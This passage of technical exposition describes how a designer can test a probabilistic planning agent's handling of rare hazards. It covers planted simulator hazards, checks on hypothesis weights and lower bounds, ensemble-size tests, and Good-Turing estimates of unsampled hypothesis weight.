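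The designer can start by planting a hazard in a simulator, such as a world in which everything looks normal under plan A and plan B loses 5,000. Since the designer knows the hazard's exact prior weight and effects, they can calculate what an ideal agent would do and compare the tested agent's choices with that. It is better if someone who didn't build the agent chooses some of the hazards, because a sampler designed around a known danger will find it. The designer should count disasters separately from average reward, as Luo and colleagues did with collisions and exploded mines, because good ordinary results in a long test can hide a few disasters.

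Next, the designer should check that the hazard's hypothesis survives updating. If the hazard is real and the updating is correct, the hypothesis's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior value. In 1,000 simulated runs where the hazard is real, this should therefore happen about ten times at most. If it happens in twenty or more runs, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, the designer should look for underflow, duplicated evidence or pruning. The runs need to include informative observations, such as gauge readings, or the test is too easy to pass.

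The designer should test the lower bound on held-out worlds, which weren't used to train or tune the agent. In each world, the agent calculates the bound for its plan, and the designer compares it with the plan's true value, averaged over enough runs to remove the effect of chance. A 99% bound should be too high in no more than 1% of worlds. If it never fails in 300 worlds, the designer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing the same for a 99.9% bound takes about 3,000 worlds. Because of the optimizer's curse, the designer should report the result for the plans the agent chooses, and separately for dangerous plans. The test worlds should also vary in ways that the training worlds didn't, or both may lack the same hazards.

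The designer should then double the ensemble or the number of samples and see how often the agent's choice changes. To test for sampling error alone, the designer should also double k, so that the worst 2 of 10 become the worst 4 of 20. Frequent changes mean that the ensemble is too small. But a stable choice is only weak evidence that it is large enough, because even 20 draws by weight have a 98% chance of missing H5, in which case both ensembles would agree on plan B. It is therefore worth repeating the test with networks that have different architectures or learned from different data.

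Finally, the agent should record how much weight it discards. If it drops H5, it records 0.001, and plan B leads plan A by 9.69 on the remaining hypotheses before rescaling. The discarded weight could reverse that lead only if plan B were more than 9,690 points worse than plan A under the dropped hypotheses. Even without knowing exactly what the agent dropped, the designer can judge whether such a loss is possible. If the agent uses a tail average, even a small discarded weight can matter, since 0.001 is a tenth of the worst 1%.

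An agent that only samples its hypotheses can't add up the weight of those it never drew, but it can estimate the total. A method due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of hypotheses drawn exactly once by the number of draws. In the earlier example, with one hypothesis at 90% and ten million sharing the rest, 1,000 draws would produce about 100 hypotheses that appear once, so the estimate is about 10%, which is correct. The method requires the sampler to draw hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weights, so it can't detect a hypothesis that the sampler is unable to produce.
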